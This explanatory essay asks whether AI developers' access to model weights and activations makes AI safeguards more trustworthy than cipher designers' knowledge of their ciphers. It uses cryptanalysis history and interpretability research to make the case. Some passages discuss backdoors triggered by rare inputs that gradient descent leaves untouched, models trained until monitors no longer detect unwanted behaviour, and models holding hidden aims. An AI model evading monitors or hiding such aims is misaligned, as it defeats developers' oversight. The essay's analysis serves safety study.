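# White-box access to AI models compared with the position of cipher designers

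## What is white-box access, and what is the argument about ciphers?

White-box access to an AI model is the ability to use the model, read the numbers inside it, and usually change them. Companies that build large language models have this access to their own models. A person who can only type questions and read the answers has black-box access.

The difference matters in a dispute about how far to trust AI safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitors that developers use to try to prevent harmful behaviour. Pessimists point to cryptography, where designers have repeatedly released ciphers they believed secure and other people have then broken them. Some reply that AI developers are better placed than those designers were, because AI developers can look inside their systems. That reply combines claims about the history of ciphers with claims about neural networks, and some could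 be true while others are false.

### One prompt inside a language model

A language model computes which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Claude 3.5 Haiku is a lightweight commercial model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024.

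The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, so the list at "is" can take in information from "Dallas" and "capital". Multi-layer perceptron layers work on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a score for every token it could output, and "Austin" gets the highest score.

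Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition. In simplified form, one step is

h = f(Wx)

where x is the list of numbers going in, W is a grid of numbers that multiplies it, f is a simple fixed function (one that turns negative numbers into zero, for instance), and h is the list coming out, which feeds the next step. The entries of W are weights. Training sets them, through a very large number of small adjustments, and afterwards they stay the same whatever the user types. The entries of x and h are activations, which the model computes afresh for each input. If the user types "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", W does not change, while the activations from that word onwards do.

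*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the company DeepSeek, describes a family of models whose weights anyone can download. The larger model has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them for each token. It has 61 layers, and each layer takes in a list of 7,168 numbers per token. That makes about 437,000 activations per token, not counting those computed within the layers. The model accepts inputs of up to a million tokens.

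A person can learn very little from so many raw numbers. Lindsey and colleagues therefore built a substitute network that represents much of the model's activity using 30 million "features", patterns that often stand for something a person can name. On the Dallas prompt they found features for Texas, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To check that the model used this intermediate step, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". They also found signs of a more direct route alongside the two-step one. Nobody could have told from the answer "Austin" alone whether the model had first identified Texas or had memorised the sentence.

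This was one of the successes. In March 2025 the method gave the team satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the same research, says the work took a few hours for a prompt of tens of words. The work is difficult because models develop their strategies during training, without developers programming them, and in Anthropic's words these strategies "arrive inscrutable to us".

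### Black-box and white-box access

The terms "black-box" and "white-box" come from software testing and security. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) adapted them to AI in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, a person can design inputs, submit them and study the outputs. With white-box access, the person has full access to the system, including its weights, activations and gradients, and can fine-tune the model (train it further). A gradient is the rate at which an output, such as the score for "Austin", changes as a particular number in the model or its input changes.

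Grey-box access covers the partial views in between, such as seeing the probability that the model assigned to each possible next word. At its broadest, it lets an auditor run any procedure on the model but not copy the weights. Casper and colleagues add a separate category, outside-the-box access, for information about how the developer made the model: its training data, source code, documentation and internal test results. A developer usually has all of this for its own models. Someone who downloads a model with public weights has white-box access but may know little about its training data.

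"Black box" has a second meaning. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), a comparison of transparency in AI and in computer security, uses the phrase for systems that people reason about only through inputs and outputs because they cannot take them apart. A model can be a black box in that sense even to a developer who has all its weights. White-box access, as Casper and colleagues define it, means having the numbers inside the model, whether or not anyone understands them.

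Their main complaint about purely black-box testing is that there are far too many possible inputs for anyone to try more than a tiny fraction. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a dialogue between a philanthropist and a security professional, illustrates this with a calculation for ordinary software. A program that takes one kilobyte of input has 2^8,000 possible inputs, or roughly 10^2,400. If 10^100 of them make the program misbehave, the share of bad inputs is about one in 10^2,300. A tester who tries a billion random inputs a second would need about 10^2,291 seconds, on average, to find one, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. An attacker who understands the program may still find a bad input, because the attacker does not choose at random.

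Prompts to a language model can be far longer than a kilobyte, so testers have to guess which ones are worth trying. Casper and colleagues report that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding failures that ordinary test sets do not cover. Their examples include backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when a secret trigger is present.

### Ciphers, keys and Kerckhoffs's principle

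A cipher turns a readable message, the plaintext, into an unreadable one, the ciphertext. In its glossary, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a cipher as a series of transformations that uses a key to do this, and defines a cryptographic key as a parameter that determines how the algorithm operates. One old and very weak cipher moves each letter forward in the alphabet by a fixed number of places. The rule is the algorithm, and the number of places is the key. With a key of 3, DALLAS becomes GDOODV.

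Cryptanalysis is the study of a cipher in order to break it. An analyst who intercepts GDOODV can try all 25 useful keys by hand. The analyst could also notice the double O, which reveals a double letter in the original word (here LL) whatever the key. According to NIST, cryptanalysis includes searching for weaknesses in the algorithm itself, such as the surviving double letter, and in its implementation, meaning the program or device that runs the algorithm.

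Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, published six requirements for military ciphers in 1883, when cryptographers chiefly wanted a secure way to use the telegraph. The second is now called Kerckhoffs's principle. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) states that a system's security must lie only in the choice of its keys, and that designers should consider everything else public knowledge. Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". The reasons are largely practical. An enemy can capture a cipher machine or bribe a clerk, and an army can change its keys far more easily than it can replace all its machines.

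Kerckhoffs's principle does not require anyone to publish a cipher. On a web page that reproduces the 1883 articles, Petitcolas notes that the designer need only treat the method as public while creating it. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* concedes that secrecy can even help a little, since an attacker must first work out what the system does, but it becomes a problem when a designer relies on it. Modern cryptographers have gone further than Kerckhoffs asked. In the competitions that NIST runs to choose cryptographic standards, every candidate must come with a full public description, and NIST invites outsiders to look for weaknesses.

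### Why people who worry about AI invoke computer security

Engineers mostly think about how to make a thing work. In *The Security Mindset*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2008) described the contrasting habit of thinking about how to make it fail. His example was SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier. Owners paint it on their valuables to prove ownership, but Schneier pointed out that someone could paint it on another person's valuables and then call the police.

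People find it hard to apply this habit to their own work. *Schneier's Law* states that any designer, beginner or expert, can produce an algorithm that they can't break themselves. David Kahn had already made much the same observation in his history of codebreaking, and in 1864 Charles Babbage remarked that even people with a moderate knowledge of the subject had great confidence in their own ciphers. Phil Zimmermann, who later wrote the encryption program PGP, devised a cipher as a student that he thought no intelligence agency could crack, and years afterwards found the same scheme in textbooks as a homework exercise. If designers are this bad at judging their own ciphers, their failure to find an attack is weak evidence that no attack exists.

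Some AI safety researchers expect the same of AI safeguards. *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset* collects several statements of this view. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano holds that "if something is an alignment problem then it's a security problem", and vice versa, partly because an adversary will probably deliberately cause any serious failure before it arises naturally. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk research group, compares the strain of designing a system smarter than its designers with that of designing a cipher against an intelligent opponent.

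One objection to the comparison is that a cipher has enemies, whereas a model, if all goes well, is not an enemy of its developer. The security professional in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* answers that malice matters less than optimisation, meaning any systematic pressure that selects for particular outcomes and so pushes a system into states its designer never imagined. Training a model is such a pressure, because it favours whatever weights score well, including weights that score well for reasons the developer did not foresee.

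The dialogue also shows how a design can rely on fewer assumptions. A careful programmer hides a file of passwords, then encrypts it, then hides the encryption key somewhere else. A better one stores only a one-way hash of each password, which the computer can check a login against but cannot turn back into the password. The system then no longer depends on the assumption that nobody will read the file. By that standard, an AI developer who has tested a model from outside and found nothing wrong is relying on a large assumption, that the tests happened to include the inputs that trigger any flaws. White-box access seems to reduce that reliance, because the developer can look for a flaw directly without first guessing the input that triggers it.

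### The argument in four premises

Someone who argues from white-box access can therefore grant that cipher designers were overconfident and that outside testing is a poor guard against overconfidence. They claim that AI developers have a remedy those designers lacked. This claim rests on four premises.

1. *Ciphers failed because of flaws that their designers could not see.* A flaw in a cipher is anything that lets an attacker recover messages or keys with less work than the designer intended. The premise is false if designers had the whole of their ciphers in view and missed the flaws anyway.

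2. *AI developers can read their models' internals.* They hold the weights and can record the activations for any input they choose. The premise is false if "reading" has to include understanding and developers can obtain the numbers but not work out what they mean.

3. *Reading the internals reveals flaws that outside testing misses.* A flaw in a model is a behaviour or aim that its developer did not intend and would not accept. Developers look for such flaws with probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations, and with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features, among other tools. The premise is false if questioning the model turns up the same flaws, or if the flaws that escape questioning escape inspection too.

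4. *The advantage lasts when the model is trained under observation.* Developers who can detect an unwanted behaviour will be tempted to train against it, and the detector then becomes part of what shapes the model. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* raises a related worry about AI metrics under the name of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, and finds no good parallel for it in security research. The premise is false if such training yields models that keep the unwanted behaviour while the monitor no longer detects it.

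The conclusion is that the record of broken ciphers is weaker evidence about AI safeguards than the pessimists suppose. A person could accept this and still think the safeguards poor. Without the first premise, the tools might still be as useful as their makers hope, but the contrast with cryptography would be gone, since cipher designers would also have been able to look and failed to notice. Without the fourth, developers could still learn a good deal from a model they had never trained against their own monitors, but they would have to be careful to keep avoiding such training.

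## Could cipher designers look inside their own ciphers?

Cipher designers could see everything inside their own ciphers. A modern cipher is specified in a short document, and its designers chose every number in it. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, scrambles a message in blocks of 64 bits over 16 rounds. Most of its strength comes from eight fixed tables of 64 entries each, which fit on a printed page. Anyone can work out by hand what DES computes at a given step for a given key and message.

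The history of modern ciphers contradicts the first premise if it means that designers had no access to the parts of their designs that contained the flaws. The premise might still hold in the weaker sense that designers looked at flaws without recognising them. DES, its successor AES, and two later designs, SIKE and Dual_EC_DRBG, failed or held up in different ways, and outsiders could read the whole design in each case.

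### DES and the attack its designers had not thought of

Each of the eight tables, known as S-boxes, takes six bits and outputs four. The rest of DES only moves bits around and adds key bits to them, which an attacker could undo with simple algebra, so the security depends on the tables. IBM designed them with advice from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and kept secret its reasons for choosing the entries. Critics suspected for years that the tables contained a back door.

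Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in chosen bits and follows how the difference changes from round to round. Some differences appear more often than they would by chance, and the attacker uses this to work out bits of the key. By 1992 Biham and Shamir had a version that worked on all 16 rounds of DES. It needs 2^47 chosen plaintexts, which are messages the attacker picks and gets the victim to encrypt. That is about 1.1 petabytes of text, so the attack was hardly practical. Biham and Shamir also found that DES would have been far weaker with randomly filled tables. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained that the team had known about the attack by 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. The team kept quiet after talking to the NSA, because publishing the design criteria would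 have revealed the technique.

The tables were much weaker against linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric published in 1993. Matsui looked for sums of bits that agree more or less often than half the time. In the fifth table, the second of the six input bits matches the parity of the four output bits (whether the number of ones is odd) for only 12 of the 64 possible inputs, compared with 32 in a balanced table. A reader with the table can confirm this in a few minutes. Shamir had reported the oddity in 1985 but had no way to exploit it.

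Matsui's contribution was to chain such imbalances together across rounds. Over 14 rounds the bias shrinks to about 2^-21. The number of messages needed to detect it is very roughly one over the square of the bias, or about 2^42, and Matsui's improved attack of 1994 used 2^43. These are known plaintexts, which the attacker only has to observe, so the requirement is easier to meet as well as 16 times smaller. Matsui ran the attack on 12 workstations and found the key in 50 days.

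IBM's designers had come close to ruling out the imbalance that Matsui found. Under one of the criteria that Coppersmith published, no single output bit could be too close to a sum of input bits. But the designers applied this criterion to each output bit separately, and the imbalance appears only when all four are added together.

Brute-force search, rather than either technique, finally broke DES. The weakness was its 56-bit key, which everyone could see from the start. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman warned in 1977 that a sufficiently expensive machine could try every key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built such a machine for under $250,000 and found a key in 56 hours.

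### AES and the limits of a proof

Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen designed the cipher that NIST adopted in 2001 as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). They knew about both attacks on DES and built AES so that they could prove bounds on each. Proving the differential bound takes only a few steps.

AES arranges a 128-bit block as a four-by-four grid of bytes. In each round it replaces every byte using one table of 256 entries, shifts the rows sideways so that the four bytes of a column land in four different columns, mixes the bytes within each column, and adds key material. (The last round leaves out the mixing.) Suppose an attacker encrypts two messages and tracks which bytes differ between them, called "active" bytes. When an active byte goes through the table, a given input difference produces a given output difference with probability at most 4/256, or 2^-6. The other operations change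 differences in ways the attacker can predict with certainty. Only active bytes passing through the table reduce the attacker's chance of predicting the differences, so the designers had to make sure there would be many of them.

The designers did this with the mixing step. If a column has any active byte, the active bytes entering and leaving the step total at least five. This bound can be used to count active bytes over four rounds.

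1. Take one active column in the mixing step of round 2, with a active bytes going in and b coming out. Then a + b is at least 5.
2. Because of the row shift, the a bytes came from a different columns in round 1, and the b bytes go to b different columns in round 3. Round 1 therefore mixes at least a active columns, and round 3 at least b.
3. Each active column in round 1 accounts for at least five active bytes in the table lookups of rounds 1 and 2. Each active column in round 3 accounts for at least five in rounds 3 and 4.
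4. The total is at least 5a + 5b, which is at least 25.

A differential trail is a full specification of the difference at every step. Over four rounds a trail has probability at most

(2^-6)^25 = 2^-150

if the rounds behave independently, which is an approximation. Only 2^127 pairs of blocks have a given starting difference. An attacker who encrypted every possible block would expect 2^-23 pairs to follow the trail, or one chance in about eight million of seeing even one. The shortest version of AES has ten rounds.

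This bound is about as much as anyone has got from complete knowledge of a cipher, and it covers only one kind of attack. It applies to a single trail, but an attacker can add up the probabilities of all the trails that share a start and an end. Separate proofs limit that sum, though less tightly. An attacker can also use differences that never occur, which an upper limit on probability does not rule out. In 2009 Alex Biryukov and Dmitry Khovratovich attacked the full versions of AES with 192-bit and 256-bit keys by assuming that the victim uses several keys with a known relation between them. The differences then enter through the key, where the calculation above assumes there are none. The attack is unrealistic in practice, but it takes less work than trying every key. The AES specification also contains no timings, and in 2005 Daniel Bernstein recovered an AES key by timing a server. This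 worked because looking up a table entry takes longer when the entry is not in the processor's fast memory.

Another technique outside the bound is the meet-in-the-middle attack, in which the attacker computes a huge table in advance and looks up partial results in it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview improved an attack of this type on AES cut down to seven rounds. Previous attackers had to try 256 values at one stage. Claude devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, and the attack became 200 to 800 times faster. In early runs Claude had refused to try, saying there was nothing easy to find in the most-studied block cipher. After it produced the result, two researchers took nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct.

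The attack is a small advance. In *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) points out that it still takes 2^89 operations and 2^105 chosen plaintexts, and that it improves on work from 2013. The full cipher has withstood everything tried against it since 2001, including a good deal of unpublished testing by the NSA. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, Aumasson (2026) writes that Claude's failure to find a stronger attack may be the more significant result.

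### SIKE: a theorem from another field

AES requires both parties to have the same key already. Public-key cryptography lets strangers agree on a key in the open, and it needs a mathematical operation that is easy to do but hard to reverse. SIKE used elliptic curves, which are curves whose points can be added to give other points on the same curve. Each party takes a secret walk through a very large network of these curves and publishes the curve where the walk ends. Recovering the walk from its first and last curves appears hard, even for a quantum computer.

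To complete the exchange, each party must also publish where its secret walk sends certain agreed points. This extra information was part of the scheme when David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed it in 2011, and it made some people uneasy. In 2017 Christophe Petit used it to attack variants with unbalanced parameters, though not the version that the SIKE team submitted to NIST that year. NIST moved SIKE into a fourth round of evaluation in July 2022.

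Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE before the end of the month. They used a theorem about gluing two elliptic curves into a two-dimensional object, which Ernst Kani had published in 1997 for different purposes. With the published points, an attacker can guess one step of the secret walk, build the glued object, and check whether it splits as the theorem predicts for a correct guess, then move on to the next step. Castryck and Decru's program recovered a key at SIKE's lowest proposed security level in about an hour on a single processor core.

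Entrust's *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (2026), a security vendor's commentary on a more recent break, cites SIKE as evidence that public evaluation works, because the flaw became public before SIKE was widely deployed. That is reasonable, but the case is less reassuring about how well inspection finds flaws. Specialists in these curves had access to the design for 11 years, and the theorem had been in print for 25, but they had not thought to combine the two.

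### Dual_EC_DRBG: a secret outside the specification

Encryption needs unpredictable numbers. In 2006 NIST published Dual_EC_DRBG, a generator that uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. Multiplying a point by a number means adding it to itself that many times. This is easy to do and, as far as anyone knew, very hard to reverse. In simplified form, with x(...) for the horizontal coordinate of a point and s for the generator's secret internal state, each step is

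new s = x(sP), output = x(sQ), using the new s for the output.

In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that anyone who knew a number e with P = eQ could use one output to predict every later output. The generator drops 16 bits, so recovering the point sQ from an output means trying about 65,000 candidates. Multiplying sQ by e then gives the next internal state, since e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP.

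For any two such points a suitable e exists. The standard gave P and Q without adequately explaining where they came from. Whoever chose the points would know e if they had computed P from Q, but not if they had picked Q at random, independently of P. The published standard could look the same either way. Shumow and Ferguson were careful not to accuse anyone of planting a trapdoor. In 2013 newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to get a weakness into the standard. NIST withdrew the generator the following year.

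Juniper Networks had used the generator in its firewalls with its own Q. In 2012 an intruder got into the company's source code and replaced that Q with another. An engineer reading the altered code would have found the same correct program with a different unexplained constant. Juniper did not announce its discovery of the change until 2015.

The useful evidence in this case was about how the constants were made, which nobody could have learned by studying the constants themselves. Casper and colleagues would class it as outside-the-box information. Designers can supply such evidence by deriving their constants from a public procedure that leaves them no freedom to choose the values.

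### AI systems as readers of published ciphers

During 2026, AI systems began to find weaknesses in designs that people had already studied closely. The best-documented weakness is in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme (a way to prove who wrote a message) that had passed two rounds of expert review at NIST over two years. HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker who could efficiently find a certain kind of extra symmetry in the lattice could use it to attack the scheme. They left open whether anyone could find such a symmetry in HAWK's lattice.

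Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK. Anthropic estimated that the whole effort took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000, supervised by a researcher who was not an expert on lattices. Two copies of the model examined the central idea, and the first abandoned it as infeasible. The attack reduces the work needed to recover a key in a small test version from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. For the larger HAWK-512, Aumasson says security falls from 128 bits to at most 108, which is still far too high to break in practice. Doubling the key size would repair the scheme but remove most of the reason to use it. According to Green, the attack involved no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of existing tools.

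HAWK does not fit the pattern of DES and SIKE very well. People had named what to look for and had access to the lattice, but they had not searched far enough. Green thinks this is common in public-key cryptography, where too few people have worked on the underlying problems for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain.

Some of the other failures had simpler causes. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents propose and test attacks before a person reviews them. Eight published constructions failed at their stated parameters or claims. One was a commitment scheme, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope, in which the sender could change the message to any other after sealing it. None of the attacks broke the underlying hard problems. The mistakes were in how the designers had used those problems, and several involved operations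 as simple as multiplying by zero.

More serious findings are still mostly secret. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They wrote that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", but withheld their methods. Three days earlier, the US government bodies ONCD, NSA, and CISA had confirmed that AI companies' discoveries affect some cryptography in current use, but said they saw no immediate and widespread threat.

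The NSA did not identify the algorithms (Sabin, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, 2026), so cryptographers have been trying to infer them from its advice. Valsorda concludes that the widely used 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought (*What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, 2026). Hurst is less sure, because the agency's older guidance already favoured the alternatives it recommends now (*Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, 2026). Schneier says a reliable source told him that one of these curves, P-256, was broken (*NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, 2026). Cryptographers use that word for anything weaker than expected, so it need not mean that anyone can read traffic. If the source is right, one of the most heavily used curves in the world had a weakness that escaped public notice for more than 25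 years.

RSA, a public-key system from the 1970s, is still acceptable under the NSA's new advice. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin, in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), takes this as a hint that AI systems have made no progress on factoring large numbers, a problem that people have studied for about 350 years. A separate Anthropic result is a new method of attacking the lattices behind two of NIST's newer standards. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the method is far slower than known attacks at the sizes in actual use, and NIST (2026) remains confident in the standards.

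### Access without knowing what to look for

The first premise, that cipher designers could not look inside their own ciphers, is false if it means they lacked access. The designers of DES, AES, SIKE and HAWK could see every part of their designs. It is often true that designers did not recognize the flaws in what they saw, but this doesn't distinguish them from AI developers, who can also look at a flaw without recognizing it.

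Cipher designers could not see the attacker, so they had to decide in advance whether the attacker could choose messages, time a server, obtain encryptions under related keys, or know a number like e. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* recommends writing these decisions down as a threat model, including the threats that a design does not cover, so that others can quickly find out when an assumption fails. This is good practice, but the writers of a threat model can list only the threats they have imagined.

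Cipher designers also had no general method for finding attacks that nobody had yet identified. Every check in this history tested for a specific weakness, such as a difference that survives too many rounds or an output bit too close to a sum of inputs. The fifth DES table had the same imbalance in 1977 as in 1993, but between those dates the imbalance went from a curiosity to the basis of an attack.

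An AI developer is in a harder position than a cipher designer in some respects. The eight DES tables hold 256 bytes, and IBM's designers chose the entries to meet criteria they could state. DeepSeek-V4 has more than a trillion weights, and nobody chose any of them individually. A cipher also has a specification that defines exactly one correct output for every key and message, and cryptographers broadly agree that an attack counts if it beats the designers' security claim. This makes many discoveries easy to confirm. Anyone who doubts the HAWK attack can run the code on the test version and see whether it recovers a key.

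Nobody has a comparable document for a language model. Many goals for AI systems depend on context and social judgement, and *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* argues that such goals cannot be completely specified in technical terms. A developer who finds a strange pattern in the activations must work out what it does and then decide whether it is a flaw. The developer also cannot do a calculation like the AES one for a property such as "does not deceive its users", because nobody knows how to write that property as a condition on the weights.

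Two differences favour the AI developer. First, designers of ciphers like AES deliberately make them hard to untangle; Green compares the work to driving a tractor into quicksand and then burying it in cement. Ordinary training doesn't deliberately make a model unreadable, so a model may contain traces that a cipher designer would have taken care to remove. Second, the adversary may be the model itself, whereas Matsui attacked DES from outside. If a model has acquired an unwanted aim, whatever produces that aim has to be somewhere in the weights, which the developer has. But the developer cannot see an outsider who is looking for a way to misuse the model, just as IBM could not see Matsui.

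## What does access to a model's internals allow, and who has it?

Anyone who holds a model's weights can read its activations as it runs, change those activations and observe the effect, compute gradients, and rerun the same model under altered conditions. A cryptographer studying a cipher can do something very similar to each of these except computing gradients. So the second premise, that AI developers can read their models' internals, distinguishes them from cipher designers less than it first appears to.

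### Reading activations and changing them

A developer reads activations by running the model on a prompt and saving the numbers it computes along the way. In an example from Casper and colleagues, an auditor suspects that a model panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect answers and check them for pandering, and finding none in one batch is weak evidence about the next. With the activations, the auditor can train a classifier to predict whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do this, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander in this way. In practice, a capable model's activations will usually reflect what a user has said about politics, and a classifier may fail only because it is a poor one.

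A cipher designer looking for flaws can choose a key, encrypt a message and print the cipher's state after every round. An attacker can't do this to a victim's messages without the victim's key.

Changing activations shows whether the model uses what they contain. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, did this for bias in four simulated decisions: court cases, credit scoring, college admissions and medical diagnosis. They first found a direction in the activations, v, that tracks gender. In the credit test they removed explicit mentions of gender from each applicant's profile, ran the model, and at one layer replaced the activation h with

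h′ = (h − ρu) + λv

where u is the direction of v scaled to length one, ρ is how far h already leaned that way, and λ is a setting between −1 and 1. The subtraction makes the activation neutral on gender, and the addition pushes it towards male or female by a chosen amount. A model that ignores gender should give the same credit rating at every λ. The method consistently found that predictions depended substantially on protected attributes such as gender, including in settings where swapping words in the text had suggested little or no bias.

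Cyberey and colleagues altered the text in a different way to address the possible objection that the push is artificial and that no real application would produce it. This second text test also showed bias that the first had missed. The result supports their method, but also means that a black-box test could have found the problem if someone had thought of the right one.

Cryptographers do the equivalent when they flip a bit between two rounds of a cipher and follow how the change spreads. Attackers do it to real devices by disturbing a chip's power supply during encryption and comparing the faulty output with the correct one.

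### Gradients

Backpropagation is an algorithm that works backwards from a model's output and computes the gradient for every weight in a single pass. Without it, a developer of a model like DeepSeek-V4 would have to slightly change each of 1.6 trillion weights, one at a time, and rerun the model after each change.

Gradients with respect to the weights make training possible. Gradients with respect to the input help people find prompts that make a model fail. This is harder with text, because there is no word halfway between "cat" and "dog", but Casper and colleagues describe several ways around the problem. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so a human tester would be very unlikely to write them. An auditor can also search directly for activations that make the model misbehave, since activations can change by any amount. Some failures are easier to find this way.

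Cipher designers try to ensure that changing one bit of the message or key flips about half the bits of the output. Someone who guesses 55 of the 56 bits of a DES key correctly gets a result that looks as random as one from a completely wrong guess, so they can't tell that they are close. Linear cryptanalysis exploits the very faint regularities that remain. Neural networks, by contrast, can be trained only because small changes to the weights usually make small changes to the score.

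### Running the same model again

In *AI is easy to control* (2023), the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose point out that experimenters can reset an AI's "memories" after every trial, so they can repeat an experiment exactly and the AI cannot adapt to what they do. Psychologists can't do this with people, but cryptographers have always been able to do it with ciphers, and Biham and Shamir's attack on DES depends on it.

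In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects future AI to work more like a brain, objects that some systems would keep learning while they work. Reading the morning newspaper would change such a system's weights, leaving earlier experiments on it open to question. Belrose replied that experimenters could let the system learn in various environments and see what happens. The objection has little force for an ordinary language model, whose weights stay fixed in use.

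### The dispute over "white box"

The argument from white-box access began as a contrast with brains rather than a comparison with ciphers. Belrose, who led interpretability research at the AI research group EleutherAI, made it in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). Nobody can observe most of what the 86 billion neurons in a human brain are doing, or adjust its 100 trillion synapses, so parents and teachers rely on example, reward and punishment, which often fail. Belrose called neural networks "white boxes" because people have "full read-write access to their internals" and can analyse and manipulate them however they want "at essentially no cost".

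Byrnes thought the part about analysis was plainly wrong. He asked Belrose to imagine giving a software engineer a terabyte of compiled code, the form of a program that a processor runs, without the source code or comments. The engineer can look at every bit and step through the program one instruction at a time. Byrnes predicted that most engineers would still call it closer to a black box than a white box. In his view, a trained model is like a program with a billion unlabelled parameters and no documentation.

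Belrose answered that the comparison leaves out differentiability, which lets people compute gradients. Compiled code is white-box in a minimal sense, but making it do something new takes a lot of work. Given a trillion weights instead, Belrose could fine-tune the network to do many things without first working out how it functions. Byrnes replied that being easy to reshape is different from being easy to understand. An old thermostat with a broken dial can do only one thing, yet anyone can understand it after a short explanation, while a sealed box covered in knobs is easy to adjust but hard to understand.

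Pope later told another critic that the white-box point was that white-box optimisation, which uses gradients, controls a system better than black-box optimisation, even when the person using it has no idea how the system works. Pope said the point had almost nothing to do with interpretability, the study of how models work inside.

Much of this disagreement is about terminology. Byrnes proposed dropping "white box" and "black box" and listed two facts that he hoped everyone could accept. The first is that people can view all of a language model's weights and activations and run gradient descent on the weights, which they can't do even with a mouse's brain. The second is that satisfactorily explaining why a model wrote "apple" and not "banana" might take decades of work, whereas an aircraft's designers could explain an odd tendency to pitch left fairly quickly. Both statements were reasonable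 in 2023, but "decades" now looks too pessimistic for some prompts, since Lindsey and colleagues could trace how a model handled a short one in a few hours.

The second premise is true if "reading" means obtaining the numbers, but only partly true if it means understanding them. Pope's version of the argument doesn't depend on this premise. It assumes that gradient descent, the training method that repeatedly moves the weights a small step along the gradient, corrects flaws that no human has identified. Belrose calls gradient descent "almost impossible to trick" and claims that it would detect a secret plan to kill people and almost surely make the plan less likely.

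This is a substantive claim, and I-beam-simple arithmetic shows where it could fail.

 Suppose part of a network adds

w × max(0, t − 1)

to the score of some harmful output, where w is a weight and t measures how closely the input resembles a rare trigger. If t stays below 1 in every training example, this part adds zero whatever w is. The gradient for w is then zero as well, and gradient descent leaves w alone. Belrose and Pope expect training to break up such idle machinery and reuse it for something that improves performance. That could happen where the idle part shares weights with parts in use, but how often it does is a question for experiments.

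Byrnes offers people as a counterexample, since a person can keep a desire secret for years without the brain overwriting it. But he suspects that the brain learns desires by a much cruder method than gradient descent, so the example is weak evidence about language models.

### Developers and outside evaluators

Developers have all four powers over their own models, but outside evaluators mostly do not. When Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access was insufficient for rigorous audits, the publicly known voluntary outside audits had relied on that access and limited documentation. They pointed out that anyone testing a model can try only a few of the possible inputs. They also wanted auditors to be able to fine-tune models, because a little further training can bring back harmful abilities that a developer has tried to suppress.

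Developers worry that deeper access would leak their models. Casper and colleagues proposed that auditors run their tests through an interface that never releases the weights, or work on the developer's premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear plants. The interface would have to be designed carefully, because some quantities that look harmless, such as weights multiplied by activations, could let someone reconstruct the weights.

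Progress since then has been slow. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, found that outside assessments were still mostly black-box, and considered on-site work preferable but not yet feasible. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* described outsiders' grey-box and white-box access as "currently highly limited". The same month, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues noted in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that two outside groups had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. As Charnock and colleagues read the code, black-box access can meet its "best practice" standard, while white-box access falls under "more innovative" methods.

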